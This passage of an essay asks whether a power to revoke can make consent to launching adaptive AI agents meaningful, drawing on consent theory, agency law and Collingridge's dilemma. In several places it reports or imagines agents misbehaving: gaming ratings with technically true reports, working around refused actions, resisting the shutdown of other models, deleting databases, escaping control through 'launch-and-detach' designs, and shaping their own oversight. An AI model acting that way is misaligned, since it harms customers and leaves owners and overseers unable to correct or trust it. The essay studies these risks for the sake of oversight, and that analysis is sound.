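The most likely explanation is that donors usually do know enough. The woman knows what the car is worth and can lose no more than that. The gift is complete once she hands over the keys, and she doesn't have to answer for where her nephew drives. A customer-service agent, by contrast, keeps acting in the shop's name, and its mistakes can cost the owner more than the agent did. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which discusses agents that work inside people's online accounts, similarly argues that delegation is valid only while the account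 holder continues to authorise it, and that delegation without effective revocation would begin to resemble handing over the account. An owner who can't revoke the agent's authority has in effect given away the refund budget but is still responsible for how the agent spends it.

Some launches do resemble gifts. Suppose the owner puts 200 dollars into a prepaid account for an agent that buys advertisements from a fixed list, and cannot recover the money or stop the agent. The owner knows they can lose at most 200 dollars and can reasonably accept that risk. The argument from informed consent therefore supports a power to revoke when the possible losses are large or have no clear limit, but not for every launch.

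Another argument for revocability doesn't depend on what the person knew. Dougherty argues in *Fickle consent* that a person's present refusal should outweigh their past consent because giving priority to present consent best serves people's interests. They want to stay flexible, and they want others to make fewer mistakes about whether they consent. These interests extend to property. The owner may want to change plans, and a vendor that always follows the latest instruction doesn't have to guess whether an old one still stands.

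But a rule about property must also take account of the people who rely on it. If donors could reclaim gifts at any time, nobody could safely sell a car they had been given. Similarly, a vendor may have paid for a year's computing capacity because the owner signed up for a year. A cancellation fee in the contract could protect the vendor without requiring the agent to keep running.

Sun thinks the standards for giving consent should be high and those for revoking it low. Touching someone without their consent wrongs them, while leaving them alone after they have consented usually doesn't. This asymmetry is weaker in the shop, where suddenly stopping the agent can hurt customers it has promised refunds. The owner may revoke for a poor reason or no reason, but should still pay those refunds.

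### Mill on contracts without an exit

About 175 years before Sun, John Stuart Mill also objected to some irrevocable commitments because of missing knowledge. In Book V of *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he argues that governments should generally let people manage their own affairs, because people are usually the best judges of their own interests. One exception is a person who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. Mill thinks people judge well from present, personal experience, but this person decides before having any and can't reverse the decision "even after experience has condemned it".

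Mill adds that when people stay in an arrangement they are free to leave, their staying is a reason to think it benefits them, but it is no evidence of benefit if they can't leave. By this reasoning, an owner's keeping the agent for the past twelve months is some sign of satisfaction if the owner could have cancelled in any of those months, but not if the contract was unbreakable.

This inference depends on the owner's attention, since an owner who never looks at the refunds won't cancel either. A vendor could try to keep the owner attentive by asking for approval of every decision, but Jenkins and colleagues expect this to fail as cookie banners have, because people get used to agreeing. A power to revoke avoids these requests but relies on the owner to notice when something has gone wrong.

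Mill thought the law should be very wary of long commitments, though he didn't want to abolish them. It should refuse to enforce obligations that the parties couldn't competently judge. If it did enforce a long commitment, it should make sure the parties had entered into it with foresight and deliberation, and release anyone who could make a good enough case to an impartial authority. Marriage was his main example.

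Mill treated contracts about money as a partial exception. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that people should perhaps have at least some freedom to withdraw from every other kind. He might therefore have held a shop owner to a three-year contract for ordinary accounting software. But his argument in the *Principles* depends on whether people can judge what they are taking on, which is difficult when an agent rewrites itself, even if only money is at stake.

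### Revocable authority in agency law

In law, an agent is a person or firm that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A broker who sells a house for its owner is an agent, and the owner is the principal. US courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which summarizes agency law. Under it, a principal can end an agent's authority by notifying the agent, whatever the two have agreed. An owner who had promised not to withdraw for a year might owe the broker damages for breaking the promise, but the broker would still lose the authority to sell.

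The rule concerns business and property, so consent about the body isn't the only kind people can withdraw after promising not to. The rule fits the definition of agency, which requires the agent to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. An AI agent is not a person who can accept such a relationship, and the *Restatement* doesn't settle how courts should treat AI agents. But the shop's owner also wants the software to serve the shop and stay under the owner's control.

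The general rule has an exception for a "power given as security". For example, a borrower may let a lender sell a delivery van if the loan goes unpaid. This power would be useless to the lender if the borrower could cancel it on the day of the default, so it normally lasts until the borrower has paid the debt. The law allows it to be irrevocable because it exists for the lender's benefit. An agent that answers the shop's messages exists for the owner's benefit, so the general rule applies. If a bank lent money on the condition that an agent collect the repayments from the shop's takings, that agent would be closer to the exception. The owner's consent could then be meaningful even if it were irrevocable, and the debt would limit what the owner could lose.

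Under the *Restatement*, authority can also end without a revocation, when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree. A human manager who found that the shop was paying for good ratings should realise the owner would object. Software that has learned to pay for ratings may be unable to infer this, so the owner has a greater need for an explicit power to revoke.

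Agency law doesn't treat that power as a substitute for disclosure, either. An agent who wants to do something that would otherwise be disloyal, such as taking a commission from the other side, needs the principal's consent. The agent must first disclose the material facts that it knows or should know, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the work. The agent must make these disclosures even though the principal could dismiss it at any time. By the same reasoning, a vendor that has seen its agent pay for ratings can't justify staying silent on the grounds that customers can cancel.

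According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), even after a valid revocation, a principal who has presented an AI agent as authorised remains bound to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith before they hear of the revocation.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A power to revoke is useful only if the owner learns of a problem while it is still practical to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies rarely get this chance with a new technology. Early on, people can control the technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

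Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time later generations could see the pollution, too many other things depended on cars for them to be easy to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology gains supporters who have an interest in keeping it and obstruct later attempts to control it.

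The same thing can happen in a single shop. In the first week, the owner can switch the agent off and answer the messages personally, but has seen little of what it does. After a year, the owner has seen much more, but the agent is harder to switch off because two employees have left, customers expect replies at midnight, and nobody remembers how the old returns system worked. The owner also learns less by waiting than Collingridge's car makers did, because an adaptive agent keeps changing and some of what the owner learned in March may be out of date by December.

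*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't consider the dilemma insurmountable. He advised relying less on prediction and making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone at little cost. Genus and Stirling list other suggestions of his, including keeping options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing how entrenched it becomes. The shop's owner could follow this advice by keeping one employee who knows how to handle refunds. This would cost money every month, but without that employee the owner might soon have a power to revoke that they couldn't use in practice.

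Croy objects that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much flexibility is worth paying for. If mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the owner has paid an employee for nothing. To know whether the precaution is worthwhile, the owner has to predict how often things will go wrong and how badly, which Collingridge says people can't do early on. Croy argues that in complete ignorance, people would have no reason to prefer an easily corrected technology to any other and might as well choose at random.

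Collingridge thought that people could judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without predicting what would happen to it. That may be true, but Croy is right that this doesn't establish what the flexibility is worth. The shop's owner can use published tests of similar agents and descriptions of the main kinds of failure. The owner can also partly calculate how accurate their estimate has to be.

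### What the power to stop is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 how to value the chance to learn before making an irreversible choice. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their idea with a forest that could become farmland. The value of the farmland is known, but the forest may or may not contain valuable genetic information. A government that waits to find out can then farm the land for 140 or preserve the forest, which yields 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable. Waiting lets the government choose the better option in each case, which it couldn't do if it had already cleared the trees. The expected gain from waiting is called the quasi-option value.

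The gain depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The OECD notes that delay has no benefit if nothing can resolve the ignorance. If the owner of an adaptive agent postponed its launch for a year, they could learn from other shops, but not what their own agent would pick up from their customers. To learn that, they have to launch the agent, and they can use what they learn only if they can stop it.

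Suppose, in thousands of dollars, that the agent has a 0.7 chance of gaining the shop 10 and a 0.3 chance of losing it 30. If the owner can't stop the agent, the expected value of launching it is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

and the owner would do better not to launch. Now suppose the owner always notices trouble in time and stops the agent after losing only 5. The expected value becomes

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5

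The whole difference of 7.5 comes from the power to stop the agent, because the agent is no safer than before and the owner knows no more about it at launch.

In practice, the owner will miss some problems. If they catch trouble in time with probability d, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × [5d + 30(1 − d)] = −2 + 7.5d

This reaches zero when d is about 0.27, so with these numbers the launch is worthwhile if the owner would catch slightly more than a quarter of serious problems. If checking on the agent costs 1,000 dollars, the owner has to catch 40% of problems to break even. An owner who catches 60% of problems but also stops a fifth of the good agents through false alarms, before they have earned anything, can expect 1.1 instead of 2.5.

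The next table varies the chance of trouble, the kind of figure Collingridge thought nobody could supply early on. The table leaves out the burden of checking and of false alarms.

| Chance of trouble | Owner can't stop the agent | Owner catches half of problems | Owner catches every problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 7.25 | 8.5 |
| 30% | −2 | 1.75 | 5.5 |
| 50% | −10 | −3.75 | 2.5 |
| 70% | −18 | −9.25 | −0.5 |

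An owner who knows only that the chance of trouble is between 10% and 50% can't tell whether an unstoppable agent is a good investment or a terrible one. If they could catch every problem, the agent would be worth launching anywhere in that range, so they wouldn't need a more exact figure. This is the clearest way a power to stop can make up for missing knowledge. Croy thinks choosing flexibility sensibly requires predictions with at least some accuracy, and here a rough estimate may be enough. But an owner with no estimate at all still couldn't tell whether to launch, because if the chance of trouble is above about 67%, the launch isn't worthwhile even with perfect detection.

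The owner also has to estimate d, counting only the problems they would both notice and manage to stop. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents. The calculation also assumes that stopping early reduces the loss. This is true of mistaken refunds, which add up over months, but a leak of customers' addresses can do most of its damage in a minute. If the loss is still 30 after the owner stops the agent, the expected value stays at −2 whatever d is.

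*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how firms adopt AI, gives a test of whether someone really has such an option. They need a credible right to act later, a limit on what they can lose, and a meaningful decision to make then. An owner who has dismissed everyone who could replace the agent may still have the right to cancel but no real decision to make. The model also includes pilots, in which a firm pays a limited cost to learn before committing. The shop, for example, could give the agent a tenth of its messages for the first two months and keep its staff until it had seen the results.

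Economists disagree about how quickly to adopt AI when people are still learning about its risks. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that when regulators learn about harms only from real use, this generally favours faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that gradual adoption of a transformative technology is best when society can learn about its risks over time. A small early launch would fit both findings fairly well, because it starts the learning while limiting the damage. Both models concern what is best for society, though, not whether anyone has consented.

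### A good bet without valid consent

The calculation for the shop has the same limitation, since it can show when a launch is prudent but not when the consent to it is valid. In one of Sun's examples, a patient agrees to an operation to repair his broken nose but refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves the result. The surgeon had good reason to expect this, but still seriously wronged the patient by doing work he had refused.

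A person can also validly consent to a bad bet. An owner who understands that an unstoppable agent has an expected value of −2 may still launch it because they enjoy new technology. If only their own money is at risk, the launch is foolish, but they have consented to it.

Consent can also be invalid when the launch is a good bet. Suppose the vendor knows that the chance of trouble is 30% but tells the owner it is 5%. If the owner can catch every problem, the launch is still worth 5.5 at the true figure, so they would be right to go ahead. The vendor's deception still makes their consent invalid.

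The calculation does support the second step of Sun's argument. If the owner can stop the agent in time, the worst loss falls from 30 to 5, so less is at stake. The conclusion that the owner needs less information also relies on Sun's first step, that the information required for valid consent depends on the stakes. Millum and Bromwich might not accept that step, since they don't think valid consent requires understanding the risks. On their view, a power to revoke makes a launch wiser but is not what makes the consent valid. The power matters much more if, as Jacobs thinks, consent requires a real understanding of what could happen.

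The calculation also depends on whose losses it counts. If customers bore 25 of the 30 and the shop only 5, the owner's expected value would be 5.5 even if nobody could stop the agent, so they would have no financial reason to pay for a way to stop it. The expected value with everyone's losses counted would still be −2. A customer can't cancel the agent on the owner's behalf, and the owner's power to revoke doesn't help a customer who never learns what the agent has recorded about them. If the agent needs a customer's permission to keep those notes, the customer needs their own way to withdraw that permission.

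## What a power to revoke must include, and what it cannot do

Suppose the shop owner discovers in March that the agent has been paying for good ratings since January. The owner emails the vendor to withdraw the agent's permission to act for the shop, but the agent keeps answering customers because nobody has switched it off. After the vendor switches it off, the agent's memory still holds the note linking refunds to ratings, and customers whose fair claims it turned down still have not got their money back.

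### Revoking, stopping, rolling back and repairing

Revocation withdraws the permission the agent acts under. Stopping halts the agent's actions. Rollback restores an earlier state of the agent, such as the one before it wrote the note. Repair makes up for harm, for instance by paying the customers the agent wrongly refused. The table shows what each achieves alone.

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
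|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The agent no longer has permission to act | It may still be running |
| Stopping | The agent no longer acts | Its habits remain, and so does its permission if nobody withdraws it |
| Rollback | The agent loses what it learned after a chosen date | Customers still bear the harm, and the agent may learn the same habit again |
| Repair | Customers get back some or all of what they lost | The agent may harm others in the same way |

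A power cut stops the agent without revoking its permission, so it may start work again when the electricity returns. The owner can revoke only part of a permission. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) recommends separating "authorization to act from authorization to become". For example, the owner could forbid the agent to learn anything more but let it keep answering messages. The agent would keep the habits it already had, so the owner might also want to roll it back to an earlier state.

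The order of the steps can matter. If the owner restores January's version first, they may erase the agent's record of which claims it refused, and they need that record for the repair. Stopping the agent halfway through a job can also cause harm, for instance if it has cancelled a customer's old order but not yet placed the new one.

### Five conditions for a usable power

A power to revoke can make up for missing knowledge only if five conditions hold. The owner has to find out that the agent has changed, and understand the change well enough to judge it. They have to be able to stop the agent and any copies, and to do so before most of the harm happens. They also have to be able to cope with the losses from stopping, or they will keep the agent whatever they think of it.

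Because the owner needs all five, moderate weaknesses add up. If each condition holds in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones do, the share of problems the owner stops is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about a third. In the earlier example, where trouble could cost the shop 30,000 dollars, the launch was worthwhile only if the owner caught more than about 27% of problems. At 80% for each condition the owner just clears that mark, but at 75% they would catch only 24% and should not launch.

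### Finding out about a change

Software developers have more practice watching AI agents than almost anyone else. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. The participants used agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands on their computers.

In the survey, 73.9% of respondents reviewed the agents' changes by hand and 67.0% looked at logs or at the reasoning the agent displayed. Although 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% had doubts about whether agents' accounts of their actions were accurate. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues point out that people tend to overrate their own understanding, so the interviews may be closer to the truth.

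The developers also became less attentive. About a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and the researchers think this is probably an underestimate. Another 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 40.2% sometimes let agents run with little active monitoring. One developer described having three hours to deliver some work and reading none of it.

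These figures come from volunteers describing their own habits. A shop owner who isn't a programmer would probably notice less than they do, but a refund is easier to understand than a change to a program, and the total appears on a bank statement.

Fading attention is a particular problem with an adaptive agent. In the customer-service simulation by Shao and colleagues, the agent behaved steadily for 60 rounds before it suddenly became less safe. An owner who stopped monitoring it after 50 good rounds would have missed the change.

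More than half of the survey respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A record helps only if somebody reads it, and the owner can't read 50 conversations a day without losing most of the time the agent saves. Salerno and colleagues recommend making it easier to find an agent's important actions, its unexpected behaviour and the data it has accessed. The vendor could send the shop's owner a weekly page with the total refunds for each reason and any new memory note that affects payments. The owner would then have a fair chance of spotting the ratings habit in its first week.

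### Understanding what has changed

In January the agent refuses a refund for a scratched kettle, and in March it pays one for an identical scratch. The owner can see both decisions but may not know why they differ. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity". It occurs when even experts who inspect a system can't explain why its current version and a previous version give different outputs for the same input.

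Hatherley's main example is a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into a diagnostic program and accepts its answer. After an update, the doctor enters the same symptoms for a second patient and gets a different diagnosis. An update that improves a system overall can make it worse in some cases, so the newer answer isn't necessarily better. The doctor has also learned from experience when to trust the program, and some of that experience is now out of date. Hatherley cites research in which teams of people and AI systems performed worse after an update until the people had adjusted.

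Someone might object that this is a double standard, since human experts change their minds without telling their colleagues why, and medical guidelines change too. Hatherley replies that a colleague can ask the expert for reasons, whereas small updates can change a program's answers drastically for reasons that are hard to discover. One program may also affect millions of decisions, and people tend to defer to automated advice.

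This reply's point about asking for reasons is weaker for the shop's agent than for a diagnostic program. If the owner asks the agent why it paid for the scratch, it will answer in fluent English but may leave out the old note that led it to pay. The owner would do better to remove the note in a test copy and see whether the decision changes.

Hatherley considers several remedies and finds none sufficient. Explaining the current decision doesn't reveal why the earlier one was different. Software could explain the difference between two versions, but the explanations would be approximate and might make people overconfident. Developers could send a notice with each update, but this becomes impractical when updates are frequent, and the shop's agent may update itself 50 times a day. Tests can confirm that a new version is better on average, but they don't prepare users for the particular decisions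 that have changed.

Developers can also measure how much of the old version's good behaviour survives an update. The compatibility score is

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old agent handled 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the new one handles 930, including 850 of those 900. The new agent is more accurate overall, but C is 850 ÷ 900, or about 94%, because it now fails on 50 messages that the owner had reason to think it could handle. The owner could detect those 50 failures from the score, but it doesn't count cases that both versions get wrong, even if the new version's mistakes are much more serious.

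An owner doesn't need to understand a change in an agent to have the right to revoke consent. In Sun's view, the standard for withdrawing consent should be low, so unease is reason enough. But an owner who can't interpret the change will sometimes stop a good agent or keep a bad one. They also won't know which part of the permission to withdraw or which older version to restore.

### Stopping every copy in time

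Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. Stopping one agent on one's own computer is fairly simple, but the shop's owner may also have to find a second copy someone started for the Christmas rush, a refund tool the agent set to run every night, and payments it has already sent to the bank. One interviewee said that when an agent handed work to several subordinate agents, it was impossible to see what those agents were doing.

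Refusing one action may not end the behaviour behind it. After another interviewee, a developer, refused several of Codex's requests, Codex stopped asking and carried on in some other way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that users often want an agent to find another route, so they recommend letting people rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. If the shop's owner forbids refunds in exchange for ratings, they should also forbid vouchers in exchange for ratings.

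*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports tests in which AI models resisted the shutdown of other models. The owner should therefore be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, such as by cutting off its access to the shop's bank account and inbox.

How much a stop saves depends on how the harm builds up. If h is the harm done at once, r is the further harm per day, and the owner takes n days to notice, u days to understand and s days to stop the agent, then

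loss = h + r × (n + u + s)

Suppose the agent wastes 60 dollars a day on ratings. An owner who checks weekly might take seven days to notice, two to work out the cause and one to reach the vendor, and would lose 600 dollars. With daily checks, the loss would be 240 dollars. More frequent checks help much less when most of the harm is in h. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) describes coding agents that deleted companies' working databases and wiped users' home directories in 2025 and 2026, each with a single command. Nobody could have revoked permission between the start of the command and the damage.

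For actions like these, the owner has to decide before the agent acts. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request for approval should state whether the user can undo the action and how. The shop's agent could refund 40 dollars without asking, since the shop can afford to lose that much, but would have to ask before deleting the customer list.

### Affording to stop

An owner who has noticed and understood the habit, and knows how to turn the agent off, may still leave it running because it has become hard to replace, as Collingridge warned. They may have to pay the vendor a cancellation fee and hire and train someone to do the agent's work. They will also lose the agent's useful notes unless the vendor lets them take a copy.

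Suppose all this comes to 6,000 dollars. An owner who thinks only about money will then put up with any misbehaviour they expect to cost the shop less than that. A vendor can therefore weaken the power to revoke by making the agent expensive to replace, without changing the contract's cancellation clause.

The expense of stopping an agent doesn't entirely remove the owner's power to revoke consent. People are free to leave jobs and marriages, although leaving is often expensive. But if stopping the agent would close the shop, Mill's point about contracts without an exit applies, and the owner's decision to keep the agent is poor evidence of approval. Before launch, the owner could work out how the shop would get through the first month after stopping the agent, and whether it could afford to.

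### Restoring an earlier version

Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's description of itself also restores its behaviour. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original self-description specified careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version specified short, decisive ones with few caveats.

Tallam compared four conditions. In the first two, the agent had no memory and was given either the original description or the edited one. In the third, it had the edited description and a memory built up from users who rewarded speed and confidence. In the fourth, Tallam restored the original description but left that memory in place. Each version answered five difficult requests, such as deciding how to handle a suspicious payment and whether to approve a vendor's contract.

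A larger model from the same family, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The untouched agent scored 2.0, and the agent with the edited description scored 7.0 whether or not it had a memory. After Tallam restored the original description, the score fell only to 5.4. The share of the shift that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or 68%. The restored agent also matched its own description badly, scoring 3.6 on that measure when the other versions scored 7.0. Someone who checked only the description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

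This test was very small, with five requests that Tallam had written, one family of models and another model as the judge. Tallam then ran a pilot with two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on ten requests with three runs each, and calculated, without a judge, how far the answers differed in meaning from those of an untouched agent. After Tallam restored the description, the answers were on average still 78% to 80% as far away as before. But editing the description without adding any memory had moved them about as far. The pilot didn't test restoring the description and clearing the memory together, so it can't establish that memory caused the lasting difference. Any extra text might have had a similar effect.

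Tallam's results concern a partial rollback. Tallam points out that if someone restored the description and cleared the memory, the model would receive exactly the same input as the untouched agent. It should behave the same way, apart from random variation. A complete rollback is therefore possible for an agent whose model doesn't change, if someone saved its memory, tools and workflow as well as its instructions. If the agent retrains its model, they would also need a copy of the old parameters.

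The part that is easiest to restore may not be the part that needs restoring. Tallam proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) ÷ (o + ε)

μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With Tallam's example values, a self-description scores 0.02 and a memory scores 0.61. Tallam chose these values as illustrations and didn't measure them, but the shop shows a similar difference. The owner can read a page of instructions in two minutes, while the note that changed the agent's behaviour is one of thousands.

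A complete rollback causes problems of its own. If the owner restores January's version in March, the agent loses its record of the refunds it promised in February. If a customer asked the shop in February to delete their address, the restored memory would contain it again, so the owner's rollback would undo the customer's revocation. The owner would need to keep a separate list of such requests and apply it after every restoration. Customers would also still remember that complaining had brought them money, so an agent with the same update procedure could easily pick up the habit again.

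### Launches that nobody can take back

All five conditions depend on somebody being able to stop the agent. Some developers have tried to build agents that people can't control after launch. In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, a public experiment of this kind. Under its rules, people were only supposed to watch. Each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token and used the proceeds to pay its running costs. An agent whose token reached a market value of 500,000 dollars could create new agents, and one that failed was supposed to shut itself down.

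For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment for four months, analysing more than 17,000 social media posts by the original agent and interviewing two developers. The agents reached a fifth generation, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. Two of its offspring, Adam and Eve, had started with identical code. After about two weeks of different conversations, Adam rejected human involvement in designing its descendants, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the agents' different memories and the randomness of language models, and say nobody could reproduce it exactly.

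People had more control over Spore.fun's agents than its rules suggested. When automated traders wiped out an early generation, the developers changed the launch procedure to protect later ones. They also kept a switch that could end any agent, and the social network X could suspend the agents' accounts, so the launch was not irrevocable. But the people who bought the tokens couldn't stop the agent whose behaviour affected the price, though they could sell, perhaps at a loss. Hu and Rong question whether anyone had adequately explained the risks to them.

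*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an irrevocable launch might involve. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that can pay for its own operation, adapt to new conditions and keep running without human help, and that no single person or company can easily shut down. At the lowest of the paper's four levels, a sponsor pays for the agent and can end it by cutting off its access. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host, which can shut it down. At the third, it can survive the loss of a host, and at the fourth, it can also adapt to adverse conditions. The paper calls the result "launch-and-detach" because the agent no longer depends on what its developer wants.

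They wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet, though they consider one possible in the near term. Agents still made errors that built up over long tasks, often damaged their existing abilities when they modified themselves, and had not shown they could earn more than they cost.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from the same spring, supports the point about money. The researchers ran six agents, designed to keep themselves going, on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each started with 600 dollars. None earned enough to survive before the money ran out, so the researchers began paying an allowance of 15 dollars a day. One agent made the project's first independent income on its 85th day, when a stranger bought its book of essays for 5 dollars. The researchers could halt any agent at any time, and saw no attempts to escape their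 control. They don't treat this as a guarantee of safety, because they had kept the agents contained.

These agents were far from supporting themselves, but stronger models have appeared since, and poor earnings are not a reliable safeguard. To keep their analysis manageable, Qu and colleagues also assume that an agent's main objective stays fixed. The experiments in which agents turned passing requests into standing goals suggest that a detached agent could be harder to predict than this assumption implies. Its launcher would be giving up the power to respond to the changes they couldn't foresee.

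### When the launcher dies

A launcher can also lose the power to revoke without choosing to. Suppose the shop's owner dies in June and nobody else knows the password. The agent, unaware of the death, keeps answering messages and paying refunds from the shop's account. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this situation through speculative design, a method that invents future institutions to expose their problems. It also covers two similar cases, in which the owner loses the means of access or the organisation that launched the agent dissolves.

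Hu and Fangting consider three responses. Somebody could terminate the agent, if it has an off switch. Society could let it carry on without an owner, but then nobody would answer for what it does. Or someone could inherit it. Hu and Fangting develop this last option in an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir.

They then look for ways to cheat their own system. A thief could forge proof that an owner had died and take over the agent. Someone profiting from a dead owner's agent could hide the death. Checks against forgery would make a verified human identity more valuable, and so more worth faking. In their last scenario, an agent invents a human owner and in effect inherits itself. None of this has happened, but the scenarios show that naming an heir protects an agent only as far as the heir's identity can be verified.

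When the owner of an ordinary shop dies, inheritance works reasonably well. The heir gains authority over the business's money and can stop the agent or give it fresh permission of their own. The heir may know less than the first owner did, so the vendor should explain the agent to them as it would to a new customer. Until the heir decides, the agent acts under a permission that nobody can withdraw. Having the agent pause after a set period without contact would limit how long this lasts.

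Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, imagine someone who wants the gap to last forever. This person writes instructions for an agent that starts work only after their death, and others can end it only by a method the person agreed to in advance. Any authenticated sign of life from the person blocks the agent's activation. Hu and Long observe that after death the person can no longer consent, repent or answer for what the agent does.

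Existing wills also outlast the people who write them, but living people carry them out. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod refused, so *The Trial* survived. An agent that nobody could overrule would have burned them. Sun's argument from missing knowledge gives little reason to keep such an agent stoppable, because it rests on what a person's later self might want, and the dead have no later self. The main reason is that the agent affects living people.

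### What revocation leaves undone

An owner who met all five conditions would still find some problems that revoking permission couldn't solve.

#### Harm that has already happened

Revocation applies only to the future. If the owner's permission covered a refund the agent issued in February, that refund remains authorised after the owner revokes the permission in March. Revocation also can't undo harm the agent has already done. If the agent gave a customer's address to the customer's violent former partner, stopping the agent protects other customers, but that customer may still have to move house.

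An owner needs the power to revoke even though it cannot change the past, just as an employer needs the power to dismiss a careless employee even though dismissal doesn't undo the employee's mistakes. Combined with repair, revocation works well for harms that build up slowly or that the owner can pay for, but not for a single act that does grave and permanent harm.

#### People who have no switch

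An agent can serve the shop well but treat some customers badly, and those customers cannot use the owner's power to revoke. The buyers of Spore.fun's tokens were in a similar position.

Giving customers powers of their own is more promising than relying on the owner to protect them in order to keep their trade. The owner's interest in keeping trade may protect a customer who knows about the harm and can shop elsewhere, but not one who never discovers it. Each customer could have the right to make the shop delete the agent's notes about them and let a person handle their messages. Letting any customer stop the whole agent would be unfair to the others who rely on it. People who don't know that the agent exists couldn't use these rights, so someone else, such as a regulator, would have to protect them.

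#### A launcher who says nothing

An owner who could have cancelled in any month, but wasn't paying attention, did not agree to whatever the agent was doing just by staying. A vendor might argue otherwise, but the argument resembles Mill's inference from staying to benefiting and fails in the same way. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating even repeated approvals as settled preferences, because people who are tired or in a hurry click through requests. They cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

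The vendor could make a better argument that a permission normally lasts until somebody withdraws it, so the owner's silence leaves the old consent in place. This is right for anything inside the original scope, such as a refund for a dented kettle, but the owner never consented to practices outside it, such as paying for ratings. Silence could count as consent to a new practice if the owner knew about it, could easily have objected, and had agreed beforehand that not replying would mean yes, so a sentence in a monthly email the owner never opened would not be enough.

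#### A judgement the agent has shaped

The owner decides whether to revoke by looking at what the agent has done, and much of that information may come from the agent. Suppose the agent writes in its monthly report that ratings are up and no complaints are outstanding. Both statements are true because the agent buys ratings and closes the complaints itself. An owner who trusts the report will see no reason to revoke.

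The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. Tallam warns that when people judge an agent by the parts they can easily read, those parts may stay the same while its behaviour changes for other reasons. An agent can also openly influence the people in charge of it. In the OpenLife experiment, some agents proposed changes to their own infrastructure, and Masumori and colleagues adopted them. The proposals may well have been good, but the agents had helped decide how they themselves would be run.

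Human employees also shape their employers' opinions, and employers deal with this by checking other sources. The shop's owner can compare refunds with the bank statement, call a few customers whose complaints the agent closed, and ask someone who doesn't use the agent's reports to review a sample of its conversations. These checks should expose the ratings habit, but they are less useful against slower influence. After the agent has answered every customer for two years, the owner may see its way of treating people as normal and may no longer remember how they would once have handled the same complaint. If the owner wrote notes before launch about how the shop should treat customers, they could at least compare the agent's conduct with a standard it didn't help write.

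## Whether anything other than revocability can keep the consent meaningful

An owner who can revoke their permission may still notice a problem too late, or find that they can't afford to act on it. They may want other protection, and if it is good enough, they might not need the power to revoke. People already make some commitments they can't take back, and others usually treat those commitments as valid. If an irrevocable launch resembles one of them, an owner could give meaningful consent to it.

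### Odysseus and the surgeon

Odysseus is the standard example of precommitment, which means binding oneself now so that a later change of mind has no effect. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas to be released. Most people think the crew are right to leave him tied up.

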